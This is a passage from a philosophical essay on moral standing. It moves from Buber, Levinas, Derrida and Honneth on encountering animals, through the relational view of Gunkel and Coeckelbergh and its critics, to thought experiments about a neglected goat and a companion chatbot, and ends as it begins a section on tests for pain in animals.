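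Winther and Myskja also describe a rule from many fishing communities. People there think it simply wrong to leave a fish gasping in a bucket, and anyone who knows how to fish knows to kill it at once. The two philosophers say that this practice depends on attention to the fish and not on a moral status based on its capacities. But nobody feels obliged to kill a harvested lettuce quickly. Killing the fish quickly is kind only if the minutes in the bucket are bad for it, so the practice seems to take for granted that fish can suffer.

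Chatbots present the opposite difficulty, since they produce fluent expressions of feeling but have no body that could flinch. In "Simulacra as Conscious Exotica" (2024), the British AI researcher Murray Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to ask when it would make sense to speak of such a system as conscious, rather than looking for a hidden fact that would settle whether it is. He starts from creatures that we can meet in a shared world and watch as they pursue their aims. We can't meet a program that only exchanges text in this way, and it learned its words of distress from human writing. Shanahan allows that people may come to talk differently about such systems as they spend more time with them. Crary's argument gives a reason for caution, because it ties pain to an urge to cringe or cry out, and the sentence "that hurts" on a screen is no evidence of such an urge. McMahan's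 objection also applies, since people who began to call chatbots conscious because the chatbots had become better company could still be mistaken.

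## Descriptions of meeting another being: Buber, Levinas, Derrida and Honneth

Shanahan starts from creatures that people can meet in a shared world, and several philosophers have tried to describe such meetings. Martin Buber (1923), in *I and Thou*, described a tree and a house cat. Emmanuel Levinas wrote about the human face, and once about a dog. Jacques Derrida (2002), in *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)*, described standing naked in front of his cat. Axel Honneth (2006), in *Reification*, relied partly on such descriptions and partly on research on infants.

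A description of a cat's gaze can show that meeting the cat didn't feel like drawing an inference from its behaviour, and readers can compare it with their own memories of cats. The description can't show by itself that the cat had the thoughts it seemed to have, or that it has a claim on anyone. Similarly, a passenger in a stationary train may feel that her own train is moving when the next one pulls out. If she describes this carefully, we can reject any theory on which people feel motion only when they are moving, but we can't conclude that her train moved. A description of a cat's gaze also doesn't show how common the experience is, since philosophers who write about their cats are probably fonder of cats than most people are.

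### Buber's tree and cat

Buber, an Austrian-born Jewish philosopher, thought people relate to whatever they meet in one of two ways, which he called I-You and I-It. A doctor who reads a patient's chart and orders a scan is treating him as an It, something to be known and used, and one case among others. If she then sits on his bed and talks to him, she may for a while stop treating him as a case and address him as a You. A "He" or a "She" can also be an It, so the division is not between people and things. Buber thought the speaker changes too, since she can say "You" in this sense only with her whole being.

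Buber's first example from nature is a tree. He can look at it as a picture, feel the movement of its growth, assign it to a species, see it as an instance of physical laws or reduce it to numbers. In all these cases it remains his object. But sometimes, "if will and grace are joined", he is drawn into a relation with the tree and it stops being an It. This doesn't require him to forget its species or its chemistry. He insists that the tree is not a product of his imagination.

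Buber asks whether the tree has a consciousness like ours and answers, "I have no experience of that." He says that he meets the tree itself, not its soul or a dryad, the tree spirit of Greek myth. So he could address it as a You without first deciding that it had an inner life. His report is therefore evidence that a person can stand in such a relation to a being without first believing that it has a mind. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can wrong a tree. Buber calls love the responsibility of an I for a You, but a person who feels responsible for a tree still has to find out what, if anything, is bad for it.

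Buber was less cautious about a house cat whose eyes he sometimes looked into. It seemed to him that the cat's glance asked, among other things, "Do I concern you?" He explains that the "I" in this question stands for a kind of self-reference without an I, for which we have no word. A moment later the glance sank back into what he calls speechless anxiety. Someone else in the room would have seen a cat look up and look away. Buber writes that the cat "undeniably" began by asking, but he supplied the wording of the question, and one can easily deny that the cat asked anything while agreeing that it was looking at him.

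Buber's meeting with the cat lasted only as long as a glance, and he thought that every You in the world has to become a thing for us again. Such a meeting might show a person that a cat matters, but it is too brief to be the source of the cat's moral standing. If the cat had standing only because someone addressed it as a You, it would lose that standing when the glance ended, which hardly anyone would accept.

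### Levinas and the face

Levinas, a French philosopher born in Lithuania, described a more demanding kind of meeting. Suppose a man is about to close his front door when he sees a stranger standing in the rain. He has to respond to her before he has thought about who she is. He may still shut the door, but that would also be a response to her. Levinas calls what confronts the man the "face", by which he doesn't mean her physical features. Derrida quotes Levinas's remark that the best way of meeting someone is not even to notice the colour of his eyes. Waldenfels, in *Levinas and the face of the other*, says that the face arises here and now without finding a place within the world. This means that the stranger confronts the man as somebody who is always more than what he knows about her.

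Levinas argued that this demand comes before knowledge. When we get to know something, we sort it under concepts we already have, and another person never quite fits them. If the man first required proof that the stranger had a mind, he would already be keeping her out. Levinas also thought the relation is unequal, so the man owes the stranger shelter whether or not she would do the same for him. In an interview excerpted in My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he cites a Jewish proverb that the other person's material needs are one's own spiritual needs.

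He plausibly feels the demand before any conscious reasoning, but it is less clear that the demand is independent of the facts about her. If the figure in the rain turns out to be a coat on a post, he will shut the door with a clear conscience. His first response therefore depended on taking the figure for a person, even though he never stopped to form that opinion. Levinas could say that the coat never had a face and only seemed to have one. That is surely right, but the man had to learn something about the coat to find that out.

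### The dog in the camp and the snake

Levinas knew from experience that people can look at a human face and feel no demand. As a prisoner of war he did forced labour in Germany, in Camp 1492, where the guards and passing civilians treated the prisoners as less than human. In his essay "The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights", he describes how a stray dog, whom the prisoners called Bobby, joined them for a few weeks. Bobby appeared at morning assembly and was waiting when they came back from work, jumping up and down and barking with delight. Levinas called him "the last Kantian in Nazi Germany" and wrote, in a passage that Tuan (2010) quotes, "For him there was no doubt that we were men."

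Levinas qualified the compliment at once by adding that Bobby lacked the brain to turn his behaviour into a universal principle, as Kant required. David Clark, in his commentary on the essay, calls what the dog offered "a semblance of respect". This seems fair, since Bobby might have greeted the guards just as happily if they had fed him. Kant would also have said that the prisoners had no direct duty to Bobby.

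Levinas's story illustrates Laitinen's objection to the view that recognition creates moral standing, since on that view the guards could have taken away the prisoners' standing by refusing to recognise them. If a dog's recognition counted too, the prisoners would have regained some standing when Bobby turned up and lost it when he left. The story moves us because we think the prisoners had moral standing all along and the guards were wrong about that.

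In 1986 three graduate students from the University of Warwick visited Levinas in Paris and asked him about animals. He said that one can't entirely refuse an animal a face, but that the human face comes first and we discover the animal's only afterwards. He didn't know whether a snake had one. He accepted that ethics extends to all living beings, because we don't want to make an animal suffer needlessly. Bentham gave the same reason, and it applies to a snake whether or not it has a face.

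Levinas's hesitation comes partly from his view of nature. He thought that living things struggle to go on existing, and that ethics begins when somebody puts another's life before her own. In the interview that My Jewish Learning excerpts, he calls ethics "against nature" because it forbids a person's natural will to put her own existence first. This may explain why he doubted that a dog could act ethically, but it doesn't explain why a dog or a snake couldn't make a claim on people, since a newborn baby makes one without putting anybody's life before her own. And if the demand of a face comes before any knowledge of its owner, Levinas can't consistently make that demand depend on the owner being human. Some of his readers have dropped this restriction, among them David Gunkel, who applies the idea to robots.

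### Derrida's cat

Derrida, a French philosopher, said at a conference in 1997 that he struggles to overcome his embarrassment when his cat sees him naked. She follows him into the bathroom every morning to ask for breakfast, but wants to be let out as soon as she sees that he is undressed and determined to make her wait. He is ashamed, and then ashamed of being ashamed in front of an animal that most people suppose has no idea what nakedness is. He insists that she is a real cat, not a symbol, and distinguishes her from the cats of poets and philosophers, including Buber's.

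Derrida concludes from the scene that the cat has a point of view and that he appears in it. He says he sees her as this irreplaceable living being before he identifies her as a member of a species. He is more careful than Buber about what her gaze means, calling it "uninterpretable". He won't assume that she can only react and never respond, and she does seem to have made him understand what she wanted at the door. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice complains that nobody can have a conversation with a kitten, because it purrs whatever you say to it. Derrida finds it odd that Alice is so confident of telling a human yes from a human no. He has a point, although we can usually ask a person what she meant when we are unsure.

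The scene leads Derrida to charge that Descartes, Kant, Heidegger, Lacan and Levinas all wrote about animals as if no animal had ever looked at them. He thinks that animals had looked at them, but that they left this out of their theories and made the animal into "something seen and not seeing". He calls this a disavowal.

Derrida's charge has exceptions, some of which he admits. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne asked whether he amused his cat more than she amused him. Derrida accuses philosophers from roughly Descartes to the present, though he thinks the disavowal runs through all of human history. He also says the charge applies to the men he discusses but not to all women. Plumwood, for example, survived a crocodile attack in 1985 and later wrote about being prey. The crocodile presumably had a point of view too, and saw her as food. So a person who discovers that an animal is looking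 at her has learned something about the animal, but she still has to work out what she owes it.

Descartes could answer the charge by saying that a cat's eyes turn towards a moving man as a weathercock turns in the wind, and that Derrida assumes what he needs to prove when he calls this a look. The bathroom scene won't persuade anyone who accepts this reply. It may still help to explain why the reply seemed so easy to make, because a philosopher who leaves out his ordinary dealings with animals also leaves out much of the evidence that they have minds. But people can take animals seriously without any such experience. Bentham's question of whether animals can suffer doesn't require anyone to meet an animal's gaze, and it applies even to animals without eyes.

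### Honneth on recognition before cognition

Honneth, a German social philosopher, argues that, in general, recognition comes before cognition, meaning the detached knowledge of facts. He builds on Georg Lukács, Martin Heidegger and John Dewey, who all held that people are first involved in their surroundings and only later step back to observe them neutrally. Dewey's example is the sentence "Man is mortal", which seems to attach a property to an object. Dewey thought this sentence grew out of a plainer one, "Men die", and out of people's concern about dying.

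The thesis could be about time or about concepts, and Honneth supports the claim about time with research on infants. At around nine months, babies begin to point things out to a parent and look at them together with her. They also take their cue from her expression when they see something new. By comparing her view of a thing with their own, they gradually learn that the thing exists independently of both. Many psychologists treated this as a purely intellectual achievement, but Michael Tomasello and Peter Hobson argued that a baby first has to be emotionally attached to the parent, because otherwise her changes of attitude wouldn't interest it.

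The evidence for this comes largely from comparisons with autistic children. On Tomasello and Hobson's account, these children have difficulty taking up another person's perspective because they are less receptive to other people's emotional presence, and their difficulties with thought and speech follow from that. This account is not very secure, because many autistic children are attached to their parents, and difficulty with emotion can occur alongside difficulty with thought without causing it.

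Even if the account is correct, it shows only that a child has to care about somebody before it can learn about the world. A biologist may owe her capacity for objective thought to her mother's affection and then study crabs without feeling any for them. Honneth accepts that coming first in time doesn't make something conceptually prior, and he calls the research only a first indication of his general thesis. To support the conceptual claim, he turns to Cavell's account of acknowledgement.

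Honneth means recognition in a very basic sense, in which you can hate or curse someone and still recognise her. He worries that people may forget that their knowledge of each other grew out of recognition, and he calls this forgetting "reification". A tennis player, for instance, may become so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is the best friend for whose sake she took up the game. In more serious cases, people begin to perceive others as mere things. Jütten (2010), in *What is Reification?*, argues that this account fails on its own terms. He objects in part to Honneth's treating reification as a disorder of society rather than a moral injury.

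Honneth gives animals, plants and things a much weaker form of recognition. He notes that Tomasello, Hobson and Cavell were writing only about relations between people. He thinks it may be ethically desirable to treat animals and plants more responsively, but he doesn't see how anyone could prove that society depends on it. He therefore adopts Theodor Adorno's idea that if I recognise other people, I should also respect what animals, plants and objects mean to them. If I cut down a pear tree that my grandmother planted and never ask what it meant to her, I fail to recognise her, and I "reify" the tree only in a derivative sense.

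Kortetmäki, in *Recognition of nature*, objects that nature then serves merely as a means of recognition between people. The result is close to Kant's indirect duties and does not protect a bird that nobody owns or cares about.

Honneth's arguments also don't justify grouping animals with tables. The infant research doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't cover how babies understand dogs. Honneth also takes from Cavell the argument that we understand an expression of pain only if we take it as calling for a response. Crary applied the same idea to dogs, but nobody could apply it to a table. This conceptual argument should have led Honneth to place the dog closer to the grandmother than to the pear tree.

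### Must the other being recognise us back?

In the tradition that Honneth comes from, recognition is normally mutual. Kortetmäki describes the standard case, in which two people each recognise the other as a person and as a competent judge of who is a person. This requirement makes sense because people need recognition from others whose judgement they respect. A violinist, for example, gains little confidence from the praise of someone whose opinion of music she thinks worthless. Crabs can't give this kind of recognition and don't need it. But the requirement helps explain how people come to respect themselves. It can't be used to decide whom we can wrong, because it would exclude newborn babies.

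Buber writes that "relation is reciprocity", which seems at first to demand mutuality as well. His readers asked what a tree could give back, and he replied in an afterword of 1957. He placed tamed animals at the "threshold of mutuality" because they often respond actively to the way a person approaches them and see through feigned tenderness. Plants can't reply, so for them and for stones he speaks of a "reciprocity of being itself". This seems to mean that the tree shows itself as a living whole to anyone who addresses it as a You. That may well describe his experience, but it isn't reciprocity in the usual sense.

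The afterword is more helpful about people. A teacher has to see the lesson from the pupil's side as well as her own. If the pupil did the same for her, they might become friends, but they would no longer be teacher and pupil. Buber says something similar about psychotherapists and their patients. These relations must stay one-sided to work, but the pupil is still fully a You. Buber also thought that an I-You relation can hold when the other person doesn't notice it. So a being's inability to return our attention doesn't by itself exclude it. Levinas would agree, since he never required the stranger to give anything in return.

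Some political theorists apply recognition to nature in the wide sense of adequate regard, which doesn't have to be mutual. Kortetmäki discusses David Schlosberg, who argues that people can fail to recognise nature when, for example, planners forget the ecological effects of a project. He suggests that we should respect nature's integrity, meaning its capacity to develop and regulate itself. But Schlosberg still has to explain why a wetland's capacity to regulate itself gives planners a reason to act for its sake, which is much the same challenge that Basl put to the defenders of plants.

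### Dolls, storms and a piece of mica

The feeling of encountering another being does not prove that somebody is there. A child who apologises to the doll she has dropped feels that something is addressing her, and so does a sailor who shouts back at a storm that seems intent on harming him. The child may feel this more strongly than Buber did with his cat, even though there is nobody in the doll.

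Buber was aware of the difficulty. He recalls contemplating a fragment of mica, a shiny mineral, and says that what happened was "only in me, not between you and me". This distinction is right, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it from the feeling alone. In the afterword he asks whether it is only a "personalizing" metaphor to say that nature addresses us. He replies that we may understand what acts on us as the action of something that has being. But a storm also acts on a sailor, so this reply doesn't distinguish the storm from the cat.

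In the same afterword he describes how a Doric column, built into the wall of a church in Syracuse, once confronted him in much the same way. If a column can be a You, then being a You is no sign of an inner life. Buber could accept this, because he had not claimed to know whether the tree had a mind. But it means that a cook can't learn from such an encounter whether a crab suffers.

The feeling can also be absent when it should be there. The guards in the camp where Levinas was imprisoned looked at the prisoners every day and saw nobody who had a claim on them. Levinas would say that the guards refused the demand made by the prisoners' faces. He would be right, but we don't know this from how the prisoners looked to the guards. Crabs and snakes are more likely than people to go unnoticed in this way, because their faces are so unlike ours.

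Changing something and seeing what happens can help show whether a thing is responding to us. The doll lies there in the same way whether or not the child apologises, and the storm doesn't change course to follow the sailor into harbour. Derrida's cat behaves differently when breakfast is late. But a response can mislead us about what produces it. Von Osten's horse was responding to people, but it took Pfungst's tests to show that it wasn't doing sums.

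## The relational view of standing and its critics

Tests like Pfungst's can show what an animal is responding to, but nobody can observe its mind directly. Singer would treat this as a reason to gather better evidence about who can suffer. Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University, the best-known defenders of the relational view, think we should stop looking for such evidence. On their view, standing comes from people's dealings with a being.

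### The argument in steps

The two philosophers each published a book on the subject in 2012. In a later joint statement, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call their target the "properties approach". Someone who follows it picks a property that is enough for standing, checks whether a given being has it, and if so concludes that the being has standing. Their case against this runs roughly as follows:

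1. Philosophers don't agree on which property gives a being standing.
2. Even if they agreed, nobody could verify that another being has the property.
3. In practice we respond to others first and ascribe properties to them afterwards.
4. So we should understand standing as an outcome of relations, and not as something that a being's properties fix beforehand.

The disagreement continues even among people who use the same word. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, gives the example of autonomy. On one definition, a machine is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct response to an interaction, which a heating timer can perhaps do. On another, it must also perceive its surroundings and learn from experience. But disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. Doctors argued for decades about what causes stomach ulcers, even though the question had a right answer.

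A relationalist could reply that doctors could run experiments, while no experiment can show whether autonomy matters morally. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, asks whether we have access to a "Book of Values" that contains the answer. We have no such book, so we can't look up whether relations give a being standing either. Coeckelbergh himself warns that "relations" could become one more dogma.

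The claim about verification has a similar weakness. Coeckelbergh argues that we can never be certain about the internal states of other entities. Later in the same paper, he asks why we should want absolute certainty and blames Descartes for the demand. He says that people who live with an animal or a robot already have tacit knowledge of it from dealing with it. If so, a vet can also know that a dog is in pain without being absolutely certain, and that knowledge is enough for Singer's argument.

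Relations aren't always easier to observe than pain, though Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call them "objectively observable". We can see that a woman feeds and walks a dog, but whether she loves it or is only minding it for her sister is partly a fact about her mind.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's most original claim is that we respond to other beings first and ascribe properties to them afterwards. On their account, we have already decided who matters when we "find" the properties that seem to justify the decision. This is plausible for a puppy. The family names it and lets it on the sofa, and somebody says that dogs have feelings only if a visitor objects. The claim is less plausible for lobsters, which British ministers set out to protect after scientists had reviewed the evidence of sentience. Few of the people involved probably had much of a relationship with a lobster. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh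 could answer that somebody must have cared about lobsters to commission the review. That is probably true, but the review could have found too little evidence of sentience to justify protecting them.

### Pigs, pets and robot seals

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel made their case for animals in a 2014 paper, "Facing Animals". They start by pointing out that most people say an animal's standing depends on what it can feel, yet eat pigs and pamper dogs, which are not very different in that respect. Singer would say they should change what they eat. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel first want to know how an animal comes to matter to people, so they replace Bentham's question about suffering with another: "What are the conditions under which an entity becomes a moral subject?"

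They borrow Levinas's idea of the face, drop his restriction to humans, and look for whatever lets an animal "take on" a face or prevents it from doing so. One such condition is whether the animal has a name. Farming families often forbid their children to name a piglet due for slaughter, because a pig with a name is hard to eat. Everyday vocabulary also matters, since "pork" reminds us less of the animal than "pig" does. So does where the animal lives. A pet shares the house, while a worker in a shed with thousands of pigs can hardly get to know one of them.

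This convincingly explains why people ignore pigs, but it is harder to see how it could support a complaint on the pigs' behalf. If standing arises through relations, and the shed prevents relations from forming, then a pig in the shed would seem to have little standing to violate. The 2014 paper avoids this difficulty by stating that its analysis does not in itself imply that we should treat farm animals more personally.

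Coeckelbergh's paper on machines begins with a similar gap between what people think and what they do. Elderly people who have Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, often stroke it, talk to it and take care that it doesn't fall. Most of them know that it is a machine. On the properties approach, their behaviour is a mistake. Coeckelbergh objects that "mere machine" is only one way a robot can appear to us, and that we shouldn't assume it is the correct one. He does not directly claim that we should regard robots as others in Levinas's sense, and he doubts that relations with robots will ever be ethical relations of that kind.

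### Does the description support the theory?

These papers contain a descriptive claim about how people come to ascribe standing. In a later chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further, stating that the roles robots play in society "can and should" determine their standing. This second claim, about what standing is and how we ought to decide it, could be false even if the descriptive claim is true.

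In the witch trials of early modern Europe, people often quarrelled with a woman first and found the evidence against her afterwards. Historians who describe this conclude that the verdict was unreliable, not that the quarrel made her a witch. If our dealings with dogs and pigs likewise come first, and we find the evidence about their inner lives afterwards, we have reason to distrust our judgements about them, but no reason to think that those dealings settle what we owe them.

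The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes more or less this position. In a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, he grants that we probably don't decide how to treat someone by listing her properties and reasoning from them, but he denies that this makes her mental properties unimportant to how we *should* treat her.

A relationalist needs a further premise to get from a description of how people ascribe moral standing to a theory of what standing is. Coeckelbergh offers one in work from 2023, where he argues that people partly create moral status by declaring it, as they create other social facts. If standing were like the value of a banknote, there would be no deeper fact for people to get wrong, and a description of how they ascribe it would also be a description of what it is.

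But this premise is the point in dispute. It is also open to McMahan's objection to Mulhall, that a society's practices would then justify themselves. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present their approach as a reversal of traditional ethics, which they say derives how we ought to treat something from what it is. An argument that starts from how people in fact ascribe standing also derives an "ought" from an "is", but it uses facts about us instead of facts about the animal.

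### Danaher's behaviourism

The philosopher John Danaher shares the worry about verification but draws a more modest conclusion from it. In "Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle" (2020), he defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that we already agree has standing, we should give the robot the same standing.

Barrow quotes the phrase "it does not matter what's going on, 'on the inside'" from Danaher's paper. The phrase makes more sense as a rule about evidence than as a denial that minds matter. Danaher allows that sentience, or some other inner capacity, may ultimately give a being standing. He argues that we judge whether our friends have this capacity by how they behave, and that the same behaviour should satisfy us about a robot.

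A critic can say that we know more about our friends than how they behave, since we also know that they were born as we were and have brains like ours. Danaher could answer that people took each other's pain seriously long before anyone knew what brains were for. That answer works well for people but less well for a machine whose makers trained it to imitate people, because its behaviour would look human whether or not it felt anything.

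His standard is also harder to meet than it looks. A chatbot can write fluently about hunger, but it never looks for food, so it matches only one small part of a hungry person's behaviour.

Danaher's view and the relational view differ in cases where nobody is watching. If a dog howls in a locked yard, its howling is evidence of distress whether or not anyone hears it, so on Danaher's view the dog already has whatever standing that distress gives it. A relationalist has to explain what the dog's standing consists in before anyone comes.

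### Humans as judge and jury

Gunkel has long complained that humans set the test for moral standing and then act as "both judge and jury" on who passes. Barrow argues that the same complaint applies to Gunkel's own relational view. A relationalist has no fixed test, but she is always human, and she decides case by case whether her relation to a robot or an animal gives it a moral claim. She also decides which robots and animals to form relations with in the first place.

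Sætra (2021) had already made a similar but more exact charge in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*. He argues that relationalists, though they don't hold that only humans count, make human perception and treatment the source of every other being's standing. On their view, what goes on inside a robot has little bearing on its standing. Sætra finds these relations oddly one-sided, because ethicists who appeal to our relationships with animals usually expect the animal to contribute something as well.

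Gunkel responds that humans don't control how a being gains moral standing. He writes that "anything might take on a face", and an animal that catches my eye may make a demand on me that I never agreed to. Barrow replies that somebody still has to judge whether the encounter counts. Relationalists could also accept that their view is human-centred and deny that this damages it. Sætra himself mentions the argument that any notion of value must reflect a human perspective, and suggests that relationalists might do better to call their view a weak form of human-centredness.

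The relational view makes moral standing depend on humans much more deeply than Singer's view does, which is awkward for philosophers who set out to reduce that dependence. Humans do all the judging in any ethics they practise, and Singer too relies on human scientists to tell him whether a pig is suffering. But their judgement doesn't produce the pig's suffering, whereas on the relational view people's responses help to produce the standing itself.

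Sætra also argues that the relational view is really a properties approach, since a being's properties largely determine how we relate to it. People in a nursing home cuddle Paro and not a filing cabinet because Paro's designers gave it soft fur and made it react to touch.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to discard properties, only to change their role. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us within a relation, and we later add the idea that they existed first and caused the relation. They reverse Sætra's phrase by calling the properties approach a camouflaged form of relationalism. The reply works fairly well for loaded words such as "intelligent", which people often apply to those they already respect. It doesn't work for Paro's fur, which was there before any patient touched it. A pig's pain seems more like the fur, because it can begin before anyone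 has met the pig.

### Whose relation counts?

Barrow argues that the relational view can't guide action, using the case of a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer. American soldiers held a funeral for Boomer and gave it two medals, but soldiers who had never served with it might have used it for spare parts. If standing depends on each person's relation to a thing, then Boomer both has standing and lacks it, and the theory offers no way to decide whose view should prevail. Barrow raises a similar problem with Jibo, a household robot that its makers advertised as something between a thing and a member of the family. He asks on what grounds a relationalist could say that a stranger who smashes a family's Jibo has wronged the robot.

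Sætra uses the example of the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, which a stranded man treats as his friend. If his feelings are enough to give the ball moral standing, a child's security blanket has it too. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which relations count, and by what criteria.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that their view makes every position equally acceptable. One of their replies appeals to pluralism, the idea that different cultures can share norms but interpret them differently. They quote the communication scholar Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that relativism means people have to establish standards cooperatively and renew them repeatedly. Barrow answers that pluralists usually begin with several basic values, whereas Gunkel has ruled out any criteria that come before the relation. Without such criteria, we can't use pluralism to decide what to do when the soldiers disagree.

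Coeckelbergh's other reply is more effective against the volleyball example. He argues that once a society has established a being's status, that status is a social fact that individuals can't change by wishing. The castaway brought his language and habits from a society where nobody owes anything to a ball. But this reply also lets the community overrule the individual when the individual is right. On this view, the first person to befriend a slave, or a pig, in a society that treated them as property would have been as mistaken as the castaway.

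Barrow says that property theories guide us simply because they state their criteria in advance, a claim that is too easy for his opponents to rebut. A cook can't apply a rule that protects all sentient beings to crabs until she knows whether crabs are sentient. Nor does stating a criterion in advance make it true. Still, the rule identifies what she would have to find out, and its answer is the same for her and for a customer who disagrees with her.

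### Machines that invite affection

Companies build some AI systems to get people to respond to them. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Society*, presents this as a problem for the relational view. People often make mistakes about whom to treat as mattering morally, and social AI makes these mistakes more likely because its designers copy the traits and forms of interaction that we take seriously in humans and animals. So we can't assume that these relations have the moral significance they appear to have. We need some further ground to distinguish relations in which we properly ascribe standing from those in which we don't. The article raises the same objection to attempts to base human moral status on relations.

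The forum essay *AI ethics is asking the wrong question* frames the worry as one about power, since a system that its makers have optimised to win attachment may gain "moral leverage" it doesn't deserve. The essay still defends a relational approach, on the grounds that these relations already exist and pretending otherwise doesn't help. Their existence is a good reason to look after the people in them, but it doesn't establish whether we owe anything to the system.

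Coeckelbergh could give a better reply. He has always said that language, technology and institutions shape our relations, so he can criticise a company for manufacturing affection for a chatbot just as he can criticise a farm for preventing affection for its pigs. But both criticisms assume that we know which way each institution distorts our view. We think the farm hides suffering because we believe that the pigs suffer. We suspect that the chatbot's charm makes us care too much because we doubt that it feels anything. If we set aside what pigs and chatbots are like, we could no longer say that people care too little about the pigs or too much about the chatbot.

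### Revisions since 2024

Some philosophers have responded to the criticisms by arguing that the relational view should consider more relations. Anna Puzio's 2024 article "Not Relational Enough?" proposes an "eco-relational" approach, which places robots in a wider network that includes the natural environment and puts less emphasis on the relation between one person and one machine. A forest can then count morally because of its ties to insects and rivers, even if nobody visits it. But some relations in a wider network are bad for one party. A tick depends on a deer, for example, and we can't tell from the network which of them we should help.

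Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in the properties approach, relational ethics and ethical behaviourism, and suggest "relational continuity" as the main standard instead. Joshua Gellers, who writes on legal rights for robots, accepted in 2020 that a relational approach must rely partly on properties. Sætra points out that such a concession undermines one of the approach's supposed advantages, which was that it avoided properties.

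The most detailed revision is a framework called RELATE. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, designed it for regulators who can't wait for philosophers to settle whether AI systems are conscious. They don't claim that any current system is. They sort interactions between people and AI into four tiers:

| Tier | Kind of interaction | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
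| 0 | Tool use | Search engine | Ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1 | Adapts to the user | Recommendation algorithm | Openness about how it adapts |
| 2 | Affective bond | LaMDA, the Google system that an engineer declared sentient in 2022 | Designers answer for the bond's effects |
| 3 | Deep bond with a system sold as a companion | Replika | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Another of the framework's principles is that any consideration for AI systems has to take account of the energy, water and minerals they consume.

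Pasandi and Pasandi say that moral consideration arises from relations, not from verified properties. Yet they also make that consideration proportional to "relational capabilities", such as the ability to respond adaptively and sustain engagement over time. These capabilities are easier to check than consciousness, but they are still properties of the system, so Sætra's objection applies here too.

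A more serious question is who benefits from the consideration. Their reason for the highest tier is that a company has built a system to produce attachment and that the user experiences the attachment as genuine. This is a strong reason to protect the user. They cite a Harvard Business School study that found users' mental health got worse after the company behind Replika changed the chatbot's personality without asking them. But if the company wronged anyone, it wronged the users, because its duty, in the terms of the opening section, concerned the chatbot but was owed to people. A regulator could adopt all four tiers and still hold that no chatbot has moral standing.

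Pasandi and Pasandi argue from fiction that moral consideration can arise without proof of an inner life. Their example is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose readers come to care about the narrator, an artificial companion, although Ishiguro never reveals whether she is conscious. They are right that it can, but Klara doesn't exist, and if readers can grieve for her anyway, their grief is poor evidence that there is really someone there.

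### A goat and a chatbot

Suppose a farmer dies, leaving a goat locked in a shed with a little water and no food. Nobody else knows about the goat. Suppose also that a company runs a companion chatbot that 100,000 people talk to every evening. They have given it names, and many say they love it. The company plans to delete it because it loses money.

If standing depends on actual relations, the chatbot has a good deal of it and the goat has none, or lost what it had when the farmer died. Hardly anyone will accept this about the goat. A relationalist could say that standing depends on *possible* relations, since any hiker who opened the door would surely respond to the goat. But Sætra anticipated this reply in discussing Paro. If it is enough that people could relate to a thing, we have to ask what makes that possible, and the answer will include what the thing is like. The hiker would respond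 to the goat because it is thin, bleats and pushes towards her, and she wouldn't respond that way to a sack of cement.

Coeckelbergh could reply more subtly that the goat does have relations with people. People bred goats to depend on them, somebody locked this one in, and neglect is itself a bad relation. This explains why the farmer owed his goat more than he owed a wild one on the mountain. But we call it neglect only because the goat needs something, and nobody would say the farmer wronged the plough he also left in the shed.

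Suppose a man buys a farm, hears a hungry goat bleating, and walks away. If his response is what confers standing, the goat has none and he has not wronged it. If the goat's bleating already gave it a claim on him, as Levinas's admirers would say, then his response didn't create that claim. The relationalist can therefore say he acted wrongly only if she gives up the view that his response determines the goat's standing. She might appeal instead to the wider society, in which people feed their goats, but then she would have to say that he would have done nothing wrong in a society where nobody did.

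Deleting the chatbot may well hurt thousands of people, and the company should take that into account. Whether it also owes the chatbot anything is easier to judge in a case where all the users have moved to a rival product and the program still runs, unused, on a server. On the relational view, the chatbot's standing has faded with their interest. This doesn't matter if the chatbot has no inner life, because there was never anyone for the company to wrong. But if it happens to have one, deletion would affect it just as it would have before the users left.

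Danaher would tell the buyer to go by what he can observe. The goat in the shed behaves like any other hungry goat, and that is enough to give it moral standing. The chatbot behaves like a person only in conversation, so its case is much weaker on this test, though Danaher could not dismiss the case if later systems did more. A defender of the capacity view would agree about the goat but be less sure about the chatbot, since no one can reliably tell whether such a system feels anything.

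The relational view is most useful for predicting how people will act. A chatbot's users would probably petition quickly to protect it, while a remote goat would get help only if a hiker happened to find it.

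## Tests for feeling in animals, and what to do when they are inconclusive

Hardly anyone would ask for an experiment before feeding a goat that bleats and pushes at the shed door. But when a crab in boiling water scrabbles at the side of the pot, a cook may say this is only a reflex. Researchers can't observe directly whether the crab is in pain, so they look for markers, which are behaviour and anatomy that would be harder to explain if the crab felt nothing.

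### Why a flinch is not enough

Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels any pain, so pain can't have caused the movement. Birch and colleagues use this example to explain why flinching is poor evidence of pain in an animal. Nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect heat, acid or damage, can trigger the movement without any feeling. In one experiment they describe, severed octopus arms still shrank from pinches and acid, though not from a gentle touch.

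After the flinch, the woman holds her hand under the cold tap and is more careful the next time she cooks. In people, pain explains this later behaviour. In a 2025 essay in *Science*, quoted by York University, the philosophers Kristin Andrews (not the Andrews who criticised Plumwood), Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo argue that when conscious experience best explains a behaviour in humans, similar behaviour in an animal is some evidence that the animal has conscious experience too.

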